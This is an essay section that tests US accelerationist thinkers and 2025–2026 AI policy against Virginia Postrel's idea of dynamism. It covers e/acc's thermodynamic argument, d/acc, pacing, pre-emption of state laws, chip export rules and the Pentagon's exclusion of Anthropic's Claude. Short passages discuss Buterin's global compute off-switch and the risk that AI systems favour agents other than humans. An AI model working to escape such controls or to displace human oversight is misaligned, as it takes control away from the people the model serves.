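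## Accelerationists: the case that they are dynamists

Accelerationists oppose directing innovation towards chosen goals, because they think nobody knows enough to choose well. Postrel made the same argument in 1998, and some of them credit her. Andreessen (2023) ends *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work he recommends in place of references. The list includes Postrel and Hayek, which shows which tradition he claims. Being on it isn't evidence that Postrel agrees with him, since it also includes John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel.

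### Markets without permission

Andreessen calls the market economy "a discovery machine". A seller guesses what people want, and if buyers stay away, the seller has to learn from this or leave the market. He adopts Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge and concludes central planning is bound to fail. He also condemns monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which established companies get officials to write rules that suit them. He denies being a utopian, and hopes material plenty will leave more room for religion, politics and different ways of living.

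He also relies on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture about 2 per cent of the value of what they invent, and everyone else gets the rest. If that holds for AI, the public has far more to lose from delay than the companies do. He therefore calls it "a form of murder" when people die because someone stopped the building of an AI that could have saved them.

The manifesto contains no policy for AI, but Adam Thierer had proposed one the year before. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) contrasts two starting points for the law. Under the precautionary principle, developers must show that a product is harmless before anyone may use it, which is what AI Now demands. Under permissionless innovation, people may try things unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. Thierer quotes Postrel's line about correctable mistakes and explains how companies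 correct them: they release a product, find out where it fails, and make the next version better and cheaper. A rule against trying prevents this learning, and it may not prevent the harm, because regulators can't write rules against failures that nobody has foreseen. Rules also become outdated, and Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 per cent of American federal regulations had never been updated.

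He would still have courts award damages and let agencies recall products and punish fraud. He even accepts precaution for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or directly threatening to life and limb", and he puts autonomous weapons in this category.

Thierer joins these conditions with "or", so a catastrophic harm would seem to qualify even if it was not immediate, and superintelligence would then be a candidate. But he also wants critics to prove a risk through proper analysis, not merely imagine it. Safety advocates may be unable to do this for a disaster that has never happened and might leave no survivors to document it. Thierer and Toner therefore agree on more than one would expect, and mainly dispute who has to prove what.

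### Open, competing AI

The e/acc movement began in 2022 with two anonymous Twitter accounts, "Beff Jezos" and "bayeslord". The first belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs a chip company, Extropic. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* records a long conversation with him from late 2023, soon after Forbes revealed his identity.

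Verdon argues for competition by analogy with his old work on quantum computers. Their bits are so delicate that stray radiation can flip them, so engineers spread each piece of information over many bits to keep damage in one place from doing harm. He thinks society should spread control of AI in the same way, because people make mistakes and others can corrupt or bribe them. If a few people run everything, an enemy needs to capture only those few. His example was OpenAI, where a handful of directors had nearly destroyed the company weeks earlier.

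He most fears a cartel of large AI companies backed by the government, and he calls for a "separation of AI and state". He wants openly available models to stay close behind the best private ones so that no company can get far ahead of the rest. He also worries that the whole industry depends on Nvidia's chips, one Taiwanese manufacturer and one maker of lithography machines, and his own company is trying to offer another kind of hardware. The e/acc founders started from this worry about concentrated power, which many safety advocates came to late.

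Fridman asked how any of this would keep AI safe. Verdon answered that whoever deploys a system should be liable for what it does, so customers would avoid unreliable products and independent auditors would appear because buyers want them. He rejected a proposal by prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. He called the figure arbitrary and said a company would spend whatever it needed to make its product reliable.

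This programme is as dynamist as any in the AI debate on the second and third questions, who decides and whether anyone needs permission. Its weakness is that liability deters a company only from damage it could pay for. A company worth $10 billion loses the same $10 billion whether it causes $20 billion of harm or ends civilisation. The victims may not be its customers, so the market won't necessarily punish it for taking the risk before any harm occurs.

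### The argument from physics

Unlike most defenders of free markets, Verdon also derives his politics from thermodynamics. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contains roughly the following derivation.

1. Matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb the energy and dissipate it as heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this "dissipative adaptation", and Verdon thinks it produced life.
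2. Living things that copy themselves use up more energy, so physics favours replication, and evolution follows.
3. Intelligence helps an organism find resources, so physics favours intelligence as well.
4. People form larger organisms, such as companies and states. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, which makes it a form of intelligence too.
5. A system like this adapts only while its parts differ from one another.
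6. Central controllers reduce those differences, because uniform things are easier to control. They also work from crude models and incomplete information.
7. People should therefore stop resisting the process and speed it up, towards a limit that Verdon calls the "technocapital singularity".

The fifth step, which is the best part of the argument, relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. If type *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of a population and grows at a fixed rate *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the average rate is *w̄*, then that type's share changes at the rate *p<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>* − *w̄*). Multiplying by *w<sub>i</sub>* and adding up all the types shows that the average rises at a rate of Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>* − *w̄*)<sup>2</sup>, which is the variance of the growth rates. For example, if every company grows by 2 per cent a year, the average stays at 2 per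 cent, but if half grow by 1 per cent and half by 3, it starts at 2 and climbs towards 3 as the faster half takes over. So variety does drive improvement, but only in whatever the system selects for. Here that is growth, so a company that grows fast because it dumps its waste in the river also raises the average.

The first step is much weaker. In the underlying physics, the ratio of a process's probability to that of the same process run backwards is *e*<sup>Δ*S*/*k*</sup>, where Δ*S* is the entropy produced and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This explains why eggs break and don't unbreak. Verdon told Fridman that configurations which dissipate more heat are exponentially more likely. But his claim compares different futures, and their relative probabilities also depend on how easily matter can reach each of them. Nor does the formula determine how fast a process happens. *The predictive power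 of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on this physics, remarks that the idea has proven "memetically sticky".

The last step is the worst, because even if the universe favours growth, it doesn't follow that people ought to. A reader replied under Verdon's notes with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. The first e/acc manifesto, which Studio Dirt quotes, also held that nothing can stop technology joined to capital, which makes it unclear why anyone should push for it. Verdon answers that expectations are partly self-fulfilling, so a gloomy society builds less. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account, likewise treats accelerationism as a corrective to gloom, which seems a better defence of the movement than the thermodynamics.

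The fifth and sixth steps don't depend on the others, which helps e/acc's case. Someone can think that central control suppresses useful variety without having any view about entropy.

### Is growth an outcome fixed in advance?

Postrel's contrast between a blueprint and an open-ended process is awkward for accelerationists, who claim to know where history is going. Verdon asks people to have faith in the process and help it reach its limit sooner. Andreessen would raise everyone in the world to the energy consumption "we have", then multiply ours by a thousand, then multiply everyone else's by a thousand too. He thinks the planet could easily hold 50 billion people.

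Andreessen also says Richard Nixon was right to propose Project Independence, which he describes as a 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power stations by 2000. Postrel's example of technocracy, the petrol ration, came from the same administration during the same oil crisis. Setting a target of 1,000 power stations 27 years ahead is also technocratic, and a clear example of a "bridge to the twenty-first century".

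An accelerationist can reply that the movement favors a direction without choosing a destination. Nobody in it claims to know what people will do with all that energy. Verdon insists that society is too chaotic for anyone to predict in detail, which is why he refuses to estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone. Most dynamists also expect growth, and they can do so without planning it.

But Verdon applies the argument from chaos selectively. If nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe, nobody can be sure that growth will include human beings either, yet he says the laws of physics make the future "better and grander". He also judges results by a standard chosen beforehand. If people in a free society gradually decided to have small families, travel less and use half as much energy, Postrel would have no complaint as long as others could live differently, but Verdon offers two choices,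 to join the acceleration or to "move back in the forest".

So the policy leaves the question open, even though the doctrine closes it somewhat. A stasist needs some means of enforcement, and neither man proposes an authority to make people grow. The long manifesto's praise for Nixon's power stations is a brief exception.

### Dynamism without people

Toner counts human agency as part of dynamism. Without it, she argues, dynamism collapses into e/acc.

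That is a reasonable reading of Verdon's notes. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that he considers himself a post-humanist. He thinks intelligence will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars, and compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. He also addresses the possibility of a rich civilisation with nobody conscious in it, saying that unconscious machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. He gives no evidence for this, and even if it is true, it would do little for the people the conscious machines replaced.

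Verdon was gentler with Fridman. He thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI. Fridman raised the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection among AI systems will favour those that don't need us. Verdon replied that people do the selecting, much as they did when they turned wolves into dogs, because the systems that keep running are the ones people pay for.

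The reply holds as long as people are the customers. If AI agents come to do much of the buying, the systems that survive will be those that suit the agents. Verdon's market would keep adapting smoothly, and no one could tell from his theory that anything had gone wrong.

Andreessen is easier to defend on this point. He says the union of technology and markets may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and that people will always be the masters of their machines. Toner's objection therefore applies much more to e/acc's philosophy than to accelerationism in general.

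### A list of enemies

Postrel's fourth rule protects criticism, competition and feedback. Andreessen believes in free speech and in challenging experts, and says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. The ideas he names include tech ethics, existential risk, social responsibility, "trust and safety" and "risk management". He says that people who hold these ideas suffer from resentment, and that techno-optimists must help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

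The manifesto doesn't break the rule, since Andreessen's diagnosis of his critics doesn't take away their right to speak, but it does make criticism less useful. A company that treats a complaint about its product as a symptom of the complainer's bitterness learns nothing from it. Trust and safety staff look for fraud and abuse on a company's service, and risk managers look for ways a plan might fail. Both supply the feedback that a discovery machine needs.

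Accelerationists can point out that Postrel also put the word "enemies" in a title, and that a manifesto is supposed to be rude. They can also point out that Andreessen's firm has since hosted a debate on its own podcast, the a16z crypto show, about whether the world should push AI as fast as possible or more carefully (*Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, March 2026). People who wanted to suppress criticism would be unlikely to host that debate.

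### Profit and philosophy

In *No Exit Opportunities*, published in American Affairs, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that Silicon Valley has mistaken a business model for a political philosophy. Investors make money by backing start-ups that disrupt established companies, so they are tempted to see all of history as a struggle between disruptors and defenders of the old order, and anyone who gets in the way of the business as an enemy of progress. Farrell accepts that the idealism is real, but thinks it makes the error harder to notice.

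Farrell's cautionary tale is Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road and assigned libertarian books to its users. Ulbricht believed competition would stop voluntary organisations like his from turning violent. But when a seller threatened to publish customers' names, Ulbricht couldn't go to the police, so he tried to hire a killer. The episode was probably a scam, and nobody seems to have died. Farrell concludes that free markets need a state that is both powerful and constrained, and that people in an open society have to live with opponents they can't defeat.

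Postrel would agree about the state, since several of her rules depend on courts. Andreessen says little about the state. He calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", which lets him avoid explaining who would settle disputes or break up the cartels he condemns. He thinks markets prevent monopolies, but Farrell notes that Peter Thiel has advised students to look for chances to build them, and that venture capitalists often hope their companies will become monopolies.

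The charge of self-interest is weaker. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so it profits from rules that let newcomers compete with Microsoft and OpenAI. Dynamists count on this kind of self-interest, as Adam Smith did in the line about the butcher that Andreessen quotes. Wanting to compete doesn't weaken a person's argument for open competition. The charge is stronger when the same investor holds a large stake in a winning company.

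The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff makes the stranger accusation that unbridled growth of AI is itself reactionary. In Postrel's sense of the word this is mostly wrong, because no previous generation lived with AI. It has more force as a remark about power, since a technology can transform everyone's work while leaving the same few people in charge. The manifesto also borrows from Italian Futurism, a movement that combined a love of machines with authoritarian politics. One paragraph paraphrases the Futurist Filippo Marinetti, another of the manifesto's patron saints, who celebrated speed and violence in 1909 and later supported Mussolini. Andreessen doesn't share those politics, but Marinetti illustrates Postrel's warning that technophiles need not be dynamists.

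In remarks on Elon Musk in January 2025, Postrel discussed "selective dynamism", or being a dynamist about some things and not others. This term describes many accelerationists better than Rushkoff's does. Farrell observed in 2024 that many technology entrepreneurs were willing to support a candidate who wanted tariffs and less immigration, the subjects on which Postrel had first noticed stasists of the left and right joining forces. An investor who opposes requiring permission for new models, but wants officials to decide who may enter the country and what may be sold there, is a dynamist about AI but a stasist about most of what Postrel's book covered.

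A defender would answer that everyone is selective. Postrel allows that government may stop people from smashing machines, and a person can be right about AI while being wrong about tariffs. That is true, so accelerationists' views on AI have to be judged on their own merits. But calling someone a dynamist because of those views is little help in predicting what they will want next.

### Defensive acceleration

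Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay "My Techno-Optimism". He shared Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought it mattered which technologies came first. He proposed d/acc, in which the *d* stands for "defensive" and also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". It aims to speed up inventions that make it easier for people to protect themselves without putting anyone in charge. The *d/acc closing panel* (2024), from the Ethereum conference Devcon, lists computer security, defence against disease, decentralised AI and better ways for the public to work out what is true.

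Buterin thinks ease of defence shapes politics. He says seafaring island powers tended towards trade and openness, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he extends the idea to "sanctuary technology", which keeps people safe without reducing their freedom. This directly answers Toner's objection, since the purpose of the scheme is for people to control their own lives.

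Much of the disagreement between Buterin and Verdon depends on whether AI grows exponentially or faster. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between their owners stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps widening. Suppose that each developer's percentage growth rate is proportional to its present ability, and that one starts 10 per cent ahead. By the time the follower's ability has increased tenfold, the leader is eleven times as able as the follower. With exponential growth, the leader would still be only 10 per cent ahead. Verdon told Fridman that he expected "one big exponential". If he is right, open competition can preserve a balance of power with little help, but in Buterin's worse case it may produce the single dominant project that both men want to avoid.

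On the four questions, the d/acc of 2023 is nearly as dynamist as e/acc and more concerned with people. It favours defensive technologies over offensive ones without fixing an outcome, and people can follow it without asking permission. But somebody has to judge which technologies are defensive, and research on viruses to make vaccines can also produce knowledge useful to terrorists. When donors or inventors make that judgment, others can judge differently, but a government that subsidised defence and restricted attack would be picking technologies.

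Buterin went further in "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025). Like Verdon, he preferred to control dangerous AI through liability. In case that wasn't enough, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI installations would contain chips that stopped working unless several international bodies provided new signatures every week.

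Under Buterin's proposal, each signature would be valid for all the machines or none of them, so the signatories couldn't favour a friend, punish a critic or judge whether a design was good. They would have far less power to shape the technology than an agency that issued licences. This would be the kind of generic rule that Postrel prefers, even though it looks like the most literal case of needing permission in the AI debate, because the permission would expire every seven days. A worldwide off switch in a few hands would still be alarming to build.

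### Going slowly in order to go fast

By late summer 2026, a milder form of restraint was being called "pacing". An open letter had called for the ability to pace the automation of AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. According to a post on Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, the letter contained three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow it down is a good response. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. Under pacing, society would choose a speed, going faster when its defences were strong and slower when its institutions couldn't cope. He adds that no one knows what this would mean in practice.

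The technology writer Venkatesh Rao argued for pacing frontier AI on grounds that accelerationists could accept. His essay *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", a version of a military saying about not fumbling in haste. Rao is critical of the safety movement. Four days after the essay first appeared, he published another whose subtitle joked that effective altruists had promised to solve AI safety and "now we have two problems". In *Cognitive Mercantilism* (Rao, 2026), he compared panic about AI to the old belief that nations can only seize wealth and never create it. Like Verdon, he regards market capitalism as a kind of intelligence.

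Rao's version therefore treats pacing as a way to go faster, whereas Buterin wants to slow some things to make people safer and freer. Nuclear power shows why an accelerationist might want pacing. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for nuclear power's failure, but the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to make the public want precaution. An AI industry that avoided a disaster like Chernobyl might well move faster over thirty years than one that didn't. This argument depends on that forecast being right, though, and a company that slows down can't be sure that its rivals will too.

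The second question is the difficult one for any kind of pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, concedes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that some group of people would have to choose a path for everybody. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving this to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had just published an essay in favour of pacing. Karpf says Amodei was worried about a commercial race, but not enough to delay selling shares in his company. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, adds that even if the leading companies sincerely want a slower pace, it would also give them useful time to deal with the overhangs that rapid advances create.

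A single company that slows down is only running an experiment, and customers can go elsewhere. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, they would form the sort of cartel that Andreessen and Verdon both denounce. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei now wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Such a law would restrict every developer it covered, but a company could comply just by waiting, without having to persuade an examiner of anything.

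## Accelerationists in government: does the record match?

Accelerationists had little chance to act on their principles until January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the White House with several of them as advisers. Andreessen had donated to Trump's campaign and helped recruit people for his administration. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, became its "AI and crypto czar". Sacks had left that post by June 2026, but in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

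Most of these men are accelerationists only in the broad sense that they want American companies to build AI fast and without asking permission, which doesn't require agreeing with Verdon's ideas about physics. They also didn't run the government, and many of the decisions below were made by Howard Lutnick at the Commerce Department, Pete Hegseth at the Pentagon and Trump. It is fair to judge accelerationists by policies they wrote, argued for or paid to promote. If they kept their jobs while a colleague pursued a different policy, that shows only that they tolerated it, which is much weaker evidence of what they believe.

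### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Sacks was one of three officials who signed it, and Dean Ball, the policy researcher whom Postrel had interviewed the year before, drafted much of it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) counted more than 90 recommendations, whose overall aim was "global dominance" in AI. They were not binding, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025) pointed out. Trump signed three related executive orders the same day, at a summit that Sacks's podcast helped to host.

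Much of the plan fits Postrel's idea of dynamism. Agencies would find and revise or repeal regulations that hold AI back, and set up "sandboxes" where companies could try out AI products under lighter rules and share what they learned. The plan encourages developers to publish model weights, partly so that start-ups don't have to depend on a company that keeps its models closed. FedScoop (2025) quoted a second reason, that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic" value. The plan creates no licence requirement for AI developers, so it passes on the third question, whether anyone needs permission before trying something. It does fairly well on the second, because open weights let many people decide what to do with a model.

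The first question, whether someone has fixed the outcome in advance, is harder to answer. The plan leaves open what people will use AI for, but it promises that America will win, which a government can't do if it leaves the result to competition.

Sacks defends the aim by pointing to China. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it. A dynamist can accept this argument, since a world that ran on models censored in Beijing would leave little room for open-ended experiment. But rivalry with China is a reason for any policy that would help America win. In 2025 that meant fewer rules for developers. People have also used the rivalry to justify subsidies, tariffs and a single national laboratory.

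The plan clearly departs from dynamism in how it treats models' output. It told agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were objective and free of "top-down ideological bias", and one of the three executive orders, on "woke AI", implemented this. The government may be selective like any other customer, and the order said it should hesitate to regulate models sold to private buyers. The order also let companies comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. But officials still have to decide which answers are neutral, and a developer that sells much the same model to everybody has a reason to please them. Sacks had complained publicly about woke AI, so he backed this policy rather than merely tolerating it.

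### Overriding the states

Accelerationists have worked hardest to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specific to AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. Seventeen Republican governors had objected that it would stop them from protecting their citizens, and Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to keep a Tennessee law that protects musicians from imitations of their voices.

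The Action Plan suggested that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they hand out money, which Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, called another attempt. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again seeking support in Congress. When that failed, Trump signed an executive order in December that created a team of government lawyers to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some broadband funding, and asked Sacks to help prepare a national law. The order proposed leaving state laws on child safety alone.

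Later drafts combined pre-emption of state laws with new federal requirements. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to losing state protections, while a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine pre-emption with a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe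 models.

Pre-emption in general is clearly an accelerationist policy. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, are major funders of a political action committee that campaigns for it. As early as 2024, Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which states would hold off. But this doesn't mean accelerationists wanted the September draft, which could have given Washington the power over releases that they oppose. That month, Sacks said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

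### One market or fifty rulebooks

Defenders of pre-emption usually argue that America should have one national market instead of fifty sets of rules. This is a serious argument on Postrel's own terms, because her dynamist rules are simple and general. A shipping container would be much less useful if Ohio and Oregon required different sizes. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily make a separate version for each state. If it follows the strictest large state's rules for all its customers, Californian legislators in effect regulate people in Texas who never voted for them. The cost of reading fifty laws also falls most heavily on small companies, while Google can hire more lawyers.

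The House bill for the 2025 moratorium exempted laws that treat AI like anything else, so the ordinary rules against fraud, negligence and discrimination would have stayed in force. It therefore isn't quite fair to criticize the moratorium for leaving AI without rules. Supporters who think the ordinary rules are enough, as Thierer largely does, were proposing the kind of simple framework that Postrel recommends.

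But Postrel also wants competing sets of rules inside a shared framework, because nobody knows in advance which will work. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024 and postponed it the following year, after businesses and the governor complained about the cost. Other states could learn from Colorado's mistake, whereas a national law passed in 2024 could have imposed the same mistake on all of them.

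Uniform rules don't have to come from Congress, either. American businesses sell goods across state lines under the Uniform Commercial Code, which legal experts drafted and state legislatures adopted one by one. Something similar has begun with AI. New York passed a law on frontier models in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had it amended to resemble California's SB 53 before it took effect. OpenAI has tried both routes. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, its chief strategist calls the state-by-state approach "reverse federalism", while its president helps to fund the campaign to override the states.

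Sacks prefers to rely on product liability, but most liability law in America is state law, so Congress would weaken that system if it overrode the states too broadly. The exemption for general laws avoids this problem, but Congress might still override a liability rule that a state wrote specifically for AI.

Pre-emption therefore does well on the first and third questions, since it leaves the outcome open and removes rules about permission. It does badly on the second, because one legislature would make a decision that fifty now share. The case for it is strongest for rules about how developers build a model, which affect every customer in the country, and weakest for rules about how a local school, landlord or police force may use one.

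### Chips

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences for large shipments of advanced chips to most of them, including friendly ones. It also put export controls on the weights of some closed models. Sacks argued that the rule would alienate allies and push them towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

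Sacks also defended selling weaker Nvidia chips to China itself, so that the Chinese company Huawei would not have the whole market there. He was more of a dynamist here than most of his opponents, because he wanted to let people buy and sell and expected American companies to stay ahead by competing. Many safety advocates would rather keep computing power scarce in China, a policy that requires licences and inspectors.

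The administration then reversed direction. Existing controls covered chips shipped to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group of officials was preparing to close this gap, and a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That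 is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, at about 15,800 units each. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work among linked data centres. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

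The government defends the rule on national security grounds. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, says that the rule stops companies from evading existing controls through third countries. If the controls on shipping are justified, this is hard to dispute, since a ban on buying a chip achieves little when anyone can rent it. But the rule fails the second and third questions. Officials decide in advance who may sell computing to whom. The American exemption also depends on who owns the data centre, whereas Postrel wants rules to apply to generic units that anyone can combine.

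The history of these controls supports Toner's objection to nonproliferation, which is that restrictions on AI become more intrusive over time. The US government began in 2022 by restricting the chips themselves. Four years later, it expects a data centre operator in Johor to find out who owns its customers' parent companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that senators have proposed bills to track individual chips and to make Japan and the Netherlands match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

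The Bureau of Industry and Security, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, so it would be wrong to blame accelerationists for it. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Smith, Detrow and Jarenwattananon (2026), in *Ex-White House AI advisor weighs in on national security*, reported on 23 November that he was back. Bessent saw no need for more limits on Nvidia's older chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The dispute was mostly between officials who fear China and officials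 who want a trade truce with it, and neither side defended the right to sell without a licence.

### Shares and special terms

In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the American chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. Most of the money came from grants that Congress had authorised under Biden but Intel had not yet received. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gave up majority control of its factories.

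Lutnick, who championed the deal, said that taxpayers should get something back for their money. He also argued that it would help security, because nearly all the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and Intel is the only American company that might make them at home on a large scale. The first argument is reasonable up to a point, since the grants were already technocratic and taking shares in return doesn't make them more so.

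However, ownership creates a new problem, because the officials who write export rules and buy chips for the military now work for an Intel shareholder. AMD and any start-up with a better idea have to compete with a company the government wants to succeed. The purchase doesn't require anyone to ask permission, so it passes the third question, but it does poorly on the first two because officials chose which company should survive and gave it the capital. The clause about the factories also discourages Intel from trying a different structure.

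The deal produced an odd alliance of the kind that interested Postrel, like the one between Buchanan and Rifkin. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed something like it in 2022, was pleased. Senator Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican, called it a step towards socialism.

The administration also sold exceptions to its own export controls. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips they sold to China. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. In December he offered to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The legal basis was doubtful, because federal law forbids the government to charge a fee for considering an export licence and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

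These bargains are worse than an ordinary licence by Postrel's standards. Someone who applies for a licence can read the conditions, and a rival can apply on the same ones. A percentage that two men settle in a conversation isn't a rule, so nobody else can plan around it. Sacks wanted the chip sales to go ahead, but that doesn't make him responsible for the price.

Sacks has a much better record on bailouts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing for data centres, then withdrew the remark after a public outcry. Sacks replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". His argument, which fits Postrel's dynamism, was that America had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

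### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether a technology company could refuse the government's terms. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The dates from 24 February onward come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

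The designation rests on a 2018 law that lets an agency exclude a supplier when someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt it. The agency can do this only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) noted that officials had historically reserved such labels for foreign adversaries.

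A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation that was already under way. The department therefore couldn't be sure that Claude would work when needed. The court rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because, in its view, the department was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not to the company's support for AI regulation. But in a parallel case in March, a federal court in northern California had granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction and found that the government had probably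 retaliated against the company for its speech.

The government's supporters have a good point about who should make military decisions. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, O'Neill (2026) argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that private companies shouldn't dictate the terms of war to an elected government. No commander wants to find out halfway through an operation that the software won't carry out a task. A buyer who dislikes a seller's conditions can also go elsewhere, which is how the market, Andreessen's "discovery machine", works.

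That justifies cancelling the contract, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth also needed to stop other companies from using Claude in their work for the department. OpenAI was already negotiating with the Pentagon, so a replacement was available. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly in a contract, and an open refusal is hard to see as sabotage. The designation fails the second question, because one official's judgment about which model suited the work replaced that of hundreds of contractors. It also does badly on the third, because those contractors lost the right to try Claude on military work. And it weakens Postrel's third rule, that people should be able to make commitments and rely on them, because suppliers now have to wonder what might happen if they hold the government to an inconvenient clause.

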